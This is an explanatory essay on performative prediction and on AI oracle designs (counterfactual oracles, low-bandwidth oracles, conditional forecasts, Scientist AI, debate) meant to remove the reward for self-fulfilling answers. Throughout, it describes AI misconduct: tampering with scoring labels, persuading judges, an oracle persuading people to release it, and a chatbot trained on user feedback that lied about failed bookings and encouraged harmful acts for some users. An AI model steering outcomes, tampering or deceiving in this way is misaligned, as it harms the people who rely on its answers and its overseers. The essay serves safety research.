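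Suppose a newspaper asks a model whether a local bank will fail this year, and the model answers yes. Readers withdraw their savings and the bank collapses, so the answer helped to make itself true. The model could earn the same reward without harming the bank. It could persuade a financial analyst who acts as the judge that the bank is failing. If it had access to the trainer's records, it could tamper with the scoring system by changing "open" to "failed". Or it could answer yes in 12 of 16 samples, and a trainer who rewards the majority answer would count those 12 as correct without checking the bank. A trainer who checked whether the bank was still open could detect the persuasion, the tampering or the mistaken vote, but would find the self-fulfilling answer correct.

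Giving an answer can also make it false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation service that names the fastest route, which then fills with cars and becomes slower than others. Sometimes a forecast is meant to prevent what it predicts. If a program warns a driver of a 90% chance of a collision and the driver brakes in time, the warning was useful, but its squared error is 0.81. Rewarding accuracy can therefore discourage warnings that work.

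### A bank with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank run to show how several forecasts can all be correct. In a simplified version, let p be the published probability that the bank will fail and f(p) the actual probability once people have read the forecast. If p is at most 0.3, readers stay calm and f(p) is 0.10. If p is at least 0.7, they panic and f(p) is 0.99. In between, it rises in a straight line:

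f(p) = 0.10 + 2.225(p − 0.3)

The fixed points are the forecasts for which f(p) = p. Two of them are 0.10 and 0.99. The third is on the sloping part, where p = 0.10 + 2.225(p − 0.3) gives 1.225p = 0.5675, so p is about 0.46.

| Published forecast | Chance of failure afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 46% | 46% | about 0.25 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

All three forecasts are honest, in the sense that each matches the actual chance once it is public. But a forecaster rewarded for accuracy does best by announcing 99%. The expected squared error of any forecast is

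(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second measures how uncertain the outcome is, and it is small when the event is nearly certain either to happen or not to happen. A forecaster that can't influence the outcome can reduce only the first term, which is why a proper scoring rule normally rewards honesty. A forecaster that can influence the outcome can also reduce the second term, by making the outcome more predictable.

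Checking the forecaster's record would not reveal the problem. If it announced a 99% chance of failure for each of 100 such banks, about 99 would fail, and its calibration would look excellent. If it had announced 10% instead, about ten would have failed.

### When a correct public forecast exists

Economists argued about such cases long before machine learning. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible, because people react to them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to reply that a correct public prediction can exist despite these reactions.

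If f(p) is the probability of a yes-or-no event once the forecast p has been given, a forecast is correct wherever the graph of f meets the diagonal f(p) = p. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve cannot be below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to events with more than two outcomes.

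The argument fails if the curve jumps. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%. In this simplified example, distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. Any forecast above 50% is then wrong because there is no wave, and any forecast of 50% or less is wrong because there is one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act only when a prediction passes a threshold. If the government tightened its rules gradually as the forecast rose from 40% to 60%, a forecast of 50% would be correct.

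Even when a correct forecast exists, it may not be the only one. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks a model how likely her start-up is to succeed. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate once her investors had read them. In choosing which one to report, the model also chooses the company's chance of success, and her question gives no basis for that choice.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

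Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are likely to default, and the higher payments make them more likely to default. They call a prediction performative if it influences its own target, and they distinguish two possible goals of training. A model is stable if, once people have reacted to its predictions, no other model would fit the resulting data better. Retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest expected error of all models when each is judged on the data that its own predictions would produce.

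They show that a stable forecast can differ from the one with the lowest expected error, using a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. Suppose that a forecast of p makes the chance 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.5). The stable forecast is 63.3%, where the forecast equals the true chance, and its expected squared error is about 0.232. A forecast of 70% raises the true chance only to 65%, so it is off by five points, but its expected squared error is slightly lower, at 0.230, because the coin has become more predictable. A forecaster that minimises expected squared error would therefore overstate the chance of heads.

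Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for randomly drawn smooth response curves, the forecast with the best expected score almost never equals the true chance, unless that forecast is 0% or 100%. Their simulations with the quadratic rule often produced errors of more than 5–10%. The forecast of 99% for the bank is an exception because f is flat there, so a small exaggeration would not make the outcome more certain. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events.

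Retraining can lead to a stable forecast even if the model is not rewarded for influencing the outcome. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast of 50% for many similar banks, and 54.5% of them fail. The trainer updates the model to forecast 54.5%, and 64.5% fail. Further rounds of retraining bring the failure rate to 87% and then 99%. A first forecast of 45% would instead lead to failure rates of 43%, 40%, 32%, 14% and finally 10%. The fixed point at 46% is unstable because f is steep there, so a small error grows with each round. Retraining is certain to converge if the slope of f is always between −1 and 1, which is a simple case of the condition Perdomo and colleagues derive for models in general.

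Convergence does not guarantee a good forecast either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest expected error. This happens, for example, with a coin whose chance of heads is 0.125 + 0.75p, where p is the announced probability of heads. Retraining leads to a forecast of 50%, which is correct but uninformative and has an expected squared error of 0.25. Announcing 0% would give the lowest possible error, 0.125, even though the true chance of heads would then be 12.5%.

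### Which training set-ups reward influence

A policy can learn from reward to exploit its influence only if the reward depends on what people did after reading the answer. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. The table gives the expected squared error of two forecasts in four training set-ups.

| Training set-up | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 99% |
|---|---|---|
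| Past events only | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Live forecasts, scored after people read them | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Live forecasts, secret until scored | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Live forecasts, with rewards summed over many questions | 0.09 plus later errors | 0.0099 plus later errors |

When a model is trained on past events, its answers cannot affect the outcomes, so the training cannot reward influence. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster this way, and the forecasting experiment in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) also used past events. But if the trainer keeps adding recent events, forecasts from earlier versions of the model will have influenced some of them, and the model's forecasts can drift towards 99%, as in the retraining example.

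Live forecasts that people read before the event create an incentive to give answers that make themselves true, but its strength depends on how the trainer compares answers. Suppose a trainer using GRPO samples eight forecasts for the bank, publishes one at random and scores all eight on the same outcome, and the bank fails with whatever probability is published. If four forecasts say 10% and four say 99%, the bank fails with probability 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.545. The 99% forecasts each get an advantage of +1 if the bank fails and −1 if it survives, for an average of +0.09. They therefore become more common, the trainer publishes them more often, and more banks fail. If their starting share had been below about 45%, they would have become rarer instead. This training strengthens whichever forecast is already common, much as majority voting does. If the trainer instead published each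 forecast for a different bank and compared the results, 99% would have the better average reward whatever its starting share.

A secret forecast cannot affect the bank, so an honest forecast again earns the most reward. Counterfactual oracles, discussed in the next section, use this idea. But secrecy is hard to maintain when people need the answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that users would probably ask the same question again in other words. If they read one of those answers, it could influence the event used to label the secret one.

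Summing rewards over many questions adds an incentive to influence later questions, even if that makes the current answer worse. For example, if a model is asked every month whether the bank is still open, the question becomes very easy once the bank has closed, so an answer that helps to close it could raise later rewards. The incentive can also apply to the number of questions. With a reward of −(p − y)², no answer can earn more than 0, so the total is highest if people stop asking. If each accurate answer earned a positive reward, the total would be highest with a rapid stream of easy questions. Training creates this incentive only if answers can affect later questions and the update credits an answer with later rewards. Standard RLVR does not credit answers this way, because each answer ends its episode.

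### Influence without a reward for it

A model trained only on past events has never been rewarded for changing an outcome. Researchers disagree about whether a capable model could still choose its answers for the effects they would have once people read them.

Rubi and Johannes argue that past events do not settle this, because different policies can earn the same rewards on them. One policy might report what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Another might report its estimate after accounting for how readers will react, and a third might choose whichever forecast has the best expected score. For a past bank with a 10% chance of failure, all three give 10%. For a live bank, the first still gives 10%, the second could give any of the three fixed points, and the third gives 99%. This resembles the vault example, where an honest reporter and one that predicted human opinion gave identical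 answers in training.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a model could come to exploit its influence even if the trainer never rewards it for doing so. Developers might build in, or training might produce, a search process that compares possible predictions by their expected scores. Selection outside the ordinary updates, such as competition between companies, could favour models whose predictions come true. A model trained on historical data might generalise from scoring well to using its influence. Finally, developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient updates.

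The main argument for expecting honest reporting is that it is simpler. Any good forecaster has to estimate probabilities, but one that maximises its score also has to work out which report would score best. This extra work does not improve the score on past events, so training on them does not encourage it. Rubi and Johannes accept this as some reason to expect honest reporting. They also think it plausible that training normally produces a model that treats each question separately, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

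How hard the extra work would be probably depends on the model. To forecast a bank run, a model already needs to predict how depositors react to bad news, such as a lower credit rating, so treating its own forecast as another piece of news may be a small step. A reasoning model could even write this step out, by considering what would happen if it announced a 10% or 99% chance of a run, though a trainer could then notice it in the reasoning.

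Honest reporting would not entirely remove the problem, because the model would still have to pick one of the bank's fixed points. It would have no incentive to prefer 99%, but it could arrive there by accident, for example by starting from a pessimistic guess and revising it until it was consistent. The harm to depositors would be the same as if the model had meant to cause the failure.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

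Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when a learning algorithm exploits its influence over its own data. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the algorithm would tend to learn it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the algorithm actually does learn it. An incentive can therefore be present for a long time without effect, then become active when somebody changes the training method.

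In the first test, a program predicted two random numbers that each averaged 0, so the best prediction for both was 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for the first number removed the randomness of the second in the next round. This raised the expected squared error on the first number by at least 0.25 and, if the second normally had a variance of 1, lowered the next round's expected error by 1. Ordinary training kept the predictions near 0. Programs often learned to exploit the effect under population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. This was especially common with large populations and frequent replacement.

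The second test was a game in which an agent played against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the algorithms to count only the current round's reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Plain training produced agents that defected, while population-based training often produced agents that cooperated.

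Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without any population, cooperating about 80–90% of the time even though it was set to ignore the future. An agent that has just cooperated usually cooperates again, so in the rounds where it benefits from having cooperated, it is mostly cooperating again. It then credits the current move with a reward that came from the earlier one.

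Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service whose program predicted which article each user would click. Its recommendations could change users' interests and drive some users away. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed the users faster and moved their interests further from where they began. At equal accuracy, it changed users more than ordinary training only when accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable programs could exploit the incentive. The researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, so it cannot show how strongly real readers would respond.

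These systems were tiny, but modern developers also select among models. A company might train 20 forecasters only on past events, publish their forecasts for a year and keep the one with the best record. If some of them tended to predict bank failures, the failures their forecasts caused would improve their records, and the company would probably keep one of those forecasters. Selection would then favour forecasters that influence events, although none of the training runs did.

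Hudson tested what happens when training does reward influence. A small network predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. Updates took into account how each prediction changed the choice. The network became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but less accurate overall, because it steered the choice towards actions whose results were easy to predict. The decision-maker's benefit stopped rising early in training. When the updates left out the effect on the choice, much as in training on past events, the manipulation decreased.

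### When users supply the reward

A chatbot can influence the people who score it more directly than a forecaster can influence a bank. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already been through safety training and behaved almost entirely well at first, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

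The closest case to a self-fulfilling answer involved simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, which led many more users to go ahead and raised its reward. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

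In other settings the chatbot changed only what users believed. For example, when a ticket-booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error. This is closer to fooling a judge, and an accurate record of bookings would have exposed the false claim.

The chatbot also learned to behave differently with different people. In simulated therapy conversations, some users rewarded encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, while others rewarded sound advice. Descriptions of the users contained hints about which kind they were. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them and to advise the rest properly. Out of 1,000 users, giving everyone sound advice would please 980, while tailoring the advice to each group would please all 1,000. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language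 found no difference between the chatbot trained at the 2% level and the untrained one.

Two remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and started talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

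No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems, so the effect on users could be much weaker. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that user ratings can contribute to flattery in a deployed model, but it does not show that the model learned to change people's behaviour to get higher ratings.

Direct evidence about language models that forecast events is harder to find. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test in which a researcher asks a model which experiment a team will run next and what the result will be. The researcher asks once after telling the model that the team will try to carry out whatever it predicts, and again after telling it that the team will ignore its answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments when it expects the team to follow its prediction, it may be using its influence to make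 the outcome predictable. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this or a similar test on a language-model forecaster.

The choice of question would matter in such a test, because a model that gives 99% for the bank might be maximising its score, or it might be an honest model that happened to settle on that fixed point. The coin with a chance of heads of 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.5) would distinguish the two, because it has only one correct forecast. An honest model that accounted for the rule would forecast about 63%, while one that maximised its expected score would forecast 70%.

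## Designs that remove the reward for self-fulfilling answers

If a forecast stays secret until after the event, scoring it rewards honesty, but nobody can use it beforehand. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose hiding a small, random share of a model's answers and training only on those, while people read and use the rest. They call this a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and this one is "counterfactual" because it learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

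### Hiding a few answers at random

Suppose the trainer hides one answer in a hundred, chosen at random after the policy answers. A program stores each hidden answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the policy for accuracy. For every other answer, the episode ends with a reward of 0, and people read the answer afterwards.

Let F be the quantity to predict, o the policy's answer, and E the event that the answer stays hidden. The reward is

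R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule. With S = −(F − o)², the expected reward is

−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (o − E(F | E))²]

P(E) is the chance that the answer stays hidden, and E(F | E) and Var(F | E) are the mean and variance of F when it does. Nobody reads a hidden answer, so this mean and variance don't depend on o. A public forecast, by contrast, could reduce the variance. The policy can raise its expected reward only by shrinking the last term, which is zero when o = E(F | E).

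In the bank example, the policy therefore learns to output 10%, the bank's chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. That figure doesn't alarm readers, so in this case the forecast is also correct after they read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke were mainly worried that an oracle would persuade people to release it from its restrictions, which would be worse than an exaggerated forecast. They assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one message would persuade people to release it, and that it could then collect the highest possible reward. Under their design, such a message gets the oracle no reward because the episode ends before anyone reads it.

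### The company example

To illustrate the design, they invented 26 companies whose profits would be 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw a prediction. When investors and customers do see one, the actual profit becomes

0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × prediction

For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the counterfactual oracle predicts 6. Once people have read this prediction, the profit is 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. If a trainer instead corrected the model to match the published result each time, the prediction would rise to 7.8 and the profit to 8.88. After the next correction, the profit would be 9.53. The prediction and the profit would eventually converge at x = 10.5, the solution of x = 4.2 + 0.6x.

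| Prediction | Profit if hidden | Squared error if hidden | Profit if read | Squared error if read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 3.24 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 20.25 | 10.5 | 0 |

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units on this task, updating it only on hidden answers. Its squared error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on the answers people read, because the actual profit was then always 30% above the prediction. By the formula, the average squared error across the 26 companies should settle at about 19 for the answers people read.

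The prediction of 10.5 is therefore more useful to anyone who wants to know what the company will actually earn. The experiment confirms the arithmetic, but its simple network could not choose answers based on their effects, so the experiment cannot test whether the design would restrain a model that could.

### Supervised learning on randomly chosen questions

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) describes the design as a form of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The model's answers don't influence the labels, training continues for as long as the model is in use, and a random draw picks the training examples after the model has answered. People may look at the question while they work out the label, as long as they don't see the model's answer.

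Training on past events also removes the reward for influence, but old data goes out of date. A clue that predicted bank failures ten years ago may be useless now. Random hiding instead takes its training questions from the same stream as the questions people are asking today. Dai quotes Paul Christiano's argument that if the model can't predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases in which people use it.

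Training can still miss rare mistakes. If a policy gives a disastrous answer to one question in 100,000, and the trainer hides one answer in 100, training will include that mistake about once in 10 million questions.

### What hidden answers cost

Learning is slow when few answers count toward training. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, 1,000 questions supply about ten labels. In the earlier example, a trainer needed roughly 340 outcomes to tell a correct forecast of 70% from a forecast of 80%, and collecting that many would take about 34,000 questions. The trainer can train the model mostly on past events and use the hidden answers to keep it up to date. Hiding a larger share speeds up learning but leaves more people without an answer.

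Giving zero reward to answers that people read can also add noise. This doesn't affect GRPO, because identical rewards produce no update. But in a method that compares rewards across different questions, a read answer with a reward of 0 would rank above a good hidden forecast with a squared-error reward of −0.09. The trainer can avoid this by skipping the update whenever people read the answer.

Hiding an answer sometimes withholds it from someone who badly needs it. If the collision-warning program were a counterfactual oracle, it would no longer lose reward for warnings that work, but its labels would have to come from drivers it did not warn. Armstrong and O'Rourke raise a related difficulty in medicine. Asking whether a treatment will work produces useful answers only if doctors try the treatment in the cases where the answer is hidden.

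Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, which is not the world its readers are in. In his start-up example, the company has a 40% chance of success if the founder and her investors hear no prediction, so the counterfactual oracle answers 40%. By his formula, telling them this would lower the chance to about 31%.

How much this objection matters depends on what the answer is for. A bank supervisor may specifically want to know what will happen if the authorities stay silent. For most weather forecasts, the correct answer is almost the same whether or not anyone reads it. The objection is strongest when the answer itself influences what people do, which is also when a trainer has the most reason to use the design.

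### More than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the draw hides the first oracle's answer, which they call an erasure. If people do this, the safeguard fails because the first oracle's best answer depends on how they will respond to the second.

The company example gives an idea of the damage. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle and each hides 1% of its answers, independently of the other. Whenever one oracle's answer is hidden, investors almost always read the other's, and suppose they react to it in the usual way. If both oracles predict x, the value that each learns to predict is

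x = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 6

This gives x ≈ 10.4, nearly the same as with training on ordinary accuracy. If both firms used the same random draw, so that both answers disappeared together, the prediction would go back to 6, but the firms are competitors and would have to coordinate to do this.

### Tampering and later questions

The design also requires a lot of trust in the program that scores the hidden answers. Dai first wrote that reward hacking could not happen if this program was secure and only measured the distance between answer and label. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the label comes from a physical system, which the oracle might be able to affect. Christiano replied that gradient descent would not push the model towards such tampering, so the problem was what goals the trained model would end up with.

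Dai changed his mind. Training cannot distinguish a model that tries to reduce its actual error from one that tries to reduce the number computed by the scoring program, because the two behave identically whenever tampering is impossible. Even the first model could reduce its error by changing the label. The trainer would need a model that acts as if it had no influence over the label, even where it does, which Dai calls "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

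A model might also accept a worse score on one question to make later questions easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that this doesn't happen, by requiring each reward to concern a single question. In the same discussion, Dai argued that ordinary updates should enforce this requirement, because each update reduces the error on the current question and so discourages the model from accepting a worse score on it. Evan Hubinger answered that training might more easily find models that also optimize for later questions, especially when real-world episodes aren't clearly separated. He agreed that population-based training would reward such models, as Krueger and colleagues later found in their experiments.

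Removing the reward for influence, like training on past events, does not determine how a capable model will behave when people read its answers. Dai therefore considers it wrong or misleading to call the design safe without qualification.

### Short lists of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer and scores it on what actually happens, but limits the model to a short list of answers that people consider safe. In the extreme case these are "yes" and "no". For a question about which of n shares will do best next week, the list would contain n company names. If the chosen share comes r-th, the reward could be

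(n − r) / (n − 1)

which is 1 for the best share and 0 for the worst.

A model that can only name a company cannot write a long message to manipulate its users, but it can still move the share price, because investors may buy whatever it names. The design suits questions where the best answer on the list stays the best after people have heard it. It is unsuited to questions where naming an unlikely event can make it likely, because the model can then choose the outcome.

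In the bank example, a single "yes" could start the run. The trainer could cap forecasts at 30%, a level that never causes panic there, but the model then couldn't warn anyone about a bank that really was going to fail.

Short answers can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, which can distinguish 32 options, and want to choose among 1,024. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. If nobody can check the first answer without the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Checking and rewarding the first answer before asking for the second prevents this, but many questions cannot be split so that the first answer can be checked on its own.

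In return, the design can handle questions where people have to act before they can learn anything about the answer. To decide which research project to fund, a funder could support the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Judging which project turned out better can be subjective, which brings back the weaknesses of relying on judges.

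### Changing the scoring rule

Trainers could also keep every answer public and look for a scoring rule that does not reward influence. Chan studied two forms of influence on a yes-or-no event, using strictly proper rules, under which only an honest report maximizes the expected score when forecasts have no influence. When forecasts did have influence, none of these rules made honesty the best strategy for any probability between 0% and 100% other than 50%. Adding a fine for discovered misreports did not help, however large the fine.

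Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a rule could at least keep the error small. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecast p that is exactly right. A smooth proper rule gives a forecast of p an expected score of G(p) + G′(p)(q − p) when the true chance is q. If people react to the forecast, q is f(p). Setting the derivative of the score to zero gives the error of a best forecast that lies between 0 and 1:

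p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p)

The slope f′(p) measures how strongly the true chance responds to the forecast. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = p² − p, so G′/G″ is p − 0.5. In the coin example, the slope was 0.25 and the best-scoring forecast was 70%, so the error is 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.05, or five percentage points, as before.

An exponential rule with G(p) = e^(Kp) makes G′/G″ equal to 1/K everywhere. With K = 25, the best forecast for the coin drops from 70% to about 64.7%, and the true chance is then 63.7%. A larger K brings the two closer. The trainer only needs to know the greatest slope that f can have, not how people will react.

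The drawback is that the penalty for a small misreport, which is proportional to G″(p), varies enormously with p. With K = 25, the same misreport loses nearly 500 million times as much score around 90% as around 10%, so a policy trained on such a reward would learn almost nothing about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that limits the error this tightly has this problem, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

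The exponential rule also doesn't solve the problem of multiple fixed points. For the bank, the forecast with the highest expected score is still 99%. The mirror-image rule, with G(p) = e^(−Kp), would favour 10% instead. A trainer could choose that rule because bank failures are bad, but would have to know in advance which outcome is bad for each question.

With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee a small error. In an election with three candidates, for example, voters could react under any such rule in a way that makes the best-scoring forecast wrong by more than a certain minimum. When the forecast influences the outcome only weakly, that minimum grows at least in proportion to the influence. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, scored by the quadratic rule, the average error was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from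 one outcome to another.

Retraining on published results avoids searching for a better score, but the fixed point it reaches depends on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also end up close to a fixed point if no single trader has much influence.

### Forecasts for each possible action

Changing the question sometimes removes the difficulty. In the Covid wave example, no single forecast could be correct, so Boeken and colleagues ask for two, one for a country with distancing and one for a country without it. The correct answers are 0% and 100%, and they stay correct whatever the government decides.

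This assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and that nothing unobserved influences both. If a trainer knows only which factors can affect which others, a correct set of conditional forecasts is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome in any other way. A government order fits these assumptions reasonably well, but a bank run fits them badly because the relevant action is the combined behaviour of thousands of depositors.

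Rewarding accuracy may not produce correct conditional forecasts, even when they exist. Suppose an investor will fund whichever of two projects has the higher forecast. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 25% chance. An honest policy gets A funded and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the policy instead reports 20% for A, the investor funds B, and the expected error falls to 0.1875. The investor ends up with the worse project, and because A is never funded, nobody finds out that its forecast was false. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent such manipulation in general, and discuss several ways around this problem.

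One design rewards the policy for the investor's success and adds a small bonus for accuracy. If a successful project is worth 1 and an accurate forecast earns up to 0.2, an honest policy has an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while one that steers the investor to B has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 ≈ 0.41. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, so the trainer needs to know roughly how large that difference is. The investor must also always take the action that looks best according to the forecasts. The policy is no longer a neutral forecaster, because its reward depends on getting people to make good choices. This may be undesirable if the design was meant to avoid a system that pursues outcomes.

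Another approach removes the reward for making events predictable. The trainer gathers n cases with the same action and the same forecast p, finds the share p̂ in which the event happened, and charges the policy

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in p̂, so the average penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. For the coin, the average penalty would now be 0.0025 for a forecast of 70% and zero for the honest forecast of 63.3%. For the bank, it would be zero for both 10% and 99%, which removes the incentive to answer 99% without creating one to answer 10%. The method needs at least two comparable cases for each action, but many important questions come up only once.

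The investor could also fund the less promising project occasionally, say one time in a hundred. The trainer divides each score by the probability of the action taken, so the score for a project with a one-in-a-hundred chance of funding is multiplied by a hundred when it is funded. Underrating project A by 30 points then lowers the policy's average score by 0.09, whichever project has the higher forecast. Chen and colleagues proposed this method in 2011. Its drawback resembles that of the counterfactual oracle, as people must sometimes act against the forecasts to preserve the incentive for accurate ones.

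Boeken and colleagues also point to Hudson's proposal to have several forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. If the forecasters all know the same things, making an event more predictable helps them equally, so none gains from doing it.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig accepts that answers will influence events, since people consult a forecaster to help them decide how to act. He worries about the model choosing among several forecasts, any of which would come true if reported, such as the start-up's 10%, 80% and 90%. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

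Readers might act on the whole set or on any part of it. Heitzig therefore requires the set C to contain exactly the probabilities that could result:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

where f(C′) is the chance of success after readers have acted on the part C′. Several sets may meet this condition, and the oracle reports the smallest. He proves that a smallest one always exists. It includes the chance of success when the oracle gives no answer, because the empty set counts as a part of every set.

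The answer becomes simple if the oracle may report only intervals and people's reactions meet three conditions. Reactions must change smoothly with the forecast, a higher forecast must never lower the chance of the event, and the reaction to an interval must fall within the range of reactions to the values inside it. The interval then runs from the chance of the event when no answer is published to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For a bank with a 50% chance of failing if no answer were published, the interval would be 50% to 99%. If that chance were 10%, as before, the interval would be the single value 10%, which is also the counterfactual oracle's answer.

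The founder in Heitzig's worked example reacts in a more complicated way, because a wide range unsettles her. The smallest set then covers 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, although either would also come true if announced. A variant that must include every fixed point gives 10% to 90%, which treats the possibilities evenly but gives the founder very little information.

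This approach makes answers less precise, and the model has the difficult task of predicting how people would react to every set it might announce. Events provide a label only for the set it does announce, which Heitzig lists as an open problem. His case for the design consists of proofs and a worked example.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build Scientist AI, a kind of AI system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In Heitzig's description of the 2026 version, a Predictor estimates probabilities, and a separate Scaffold selects which of the Predictor's outputs people will see. The Predictor's training signal never depends on the consequences of its answers.

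In training, the Predictor treats its own published answer as set from outside rather than as evidence about the world. It can then estimate what would happen after each possible answer. For the bank, it would estimate a 10% chance of failure if the published answer were 10%, and a 99% chance if it were 99%. The Scaffold chooses which answer to publish using criteria that people have written in advance and can audit, such as calibration, consistency with the predicted reaction, or the lower predicted probability of harm. Under the last criterion, it would publish 10%.

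Somebody still has to choose among the fixed points, but they do so in a written rule that people can inspect and dispute. With an accuracy reward, the choice would have been hidden in a network's training. Heitzig offers his sets as one candidate for such a rule, although his method returns a set and the Scaffold has to publish a single output.

The proposal assumes that training can produce a Predictor that does not choose answers for their effects, and past rewards alone cannot confirm this. It also excludes from training anything that happens after a forecast is published, so the Predictor must infer how people will react to its forecasts from how they have reacted to forecasts by others. These estimates will probably be least reliable if the Predictor is trusted more than any earlier forecaster.

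## Helping judges to score answers they cannot check alone

Many questions, such as whether a long argument is sound, never produce an outcome that a trainer could score. The trainer then needs a judge, and a judge working alone may reward persuasive mistakes. Several methods try to make the judge's scores more accurate without supplying the answer, mostly by using other models to point out things the judge would have missed.

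### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for rival answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the winner earns the reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018. They argued that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a false answer needs other false claims to support it and the opponent has to expose only one of them.

Suppose two debaters are asked for the sum of 1,000 numbers, and the judge has time for only a few additions. One debater says 50,120. The other has added correctly and says 50,020. The honest debater asks the liar for the sum of the first 500 numbers and the sum of the last 500. These must add up to 50,120 or the judge will notice, so at least one is false. The honest debater picks a false one and asks for the sums of its two halves. After at most ten rounds, the liar has to make a false claim about a single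 number, which the judge can look up. The judge has checked about ten additions instead of 999.

This works if the honest debater can always tell which half is false, and if the judge gets the small questions right.

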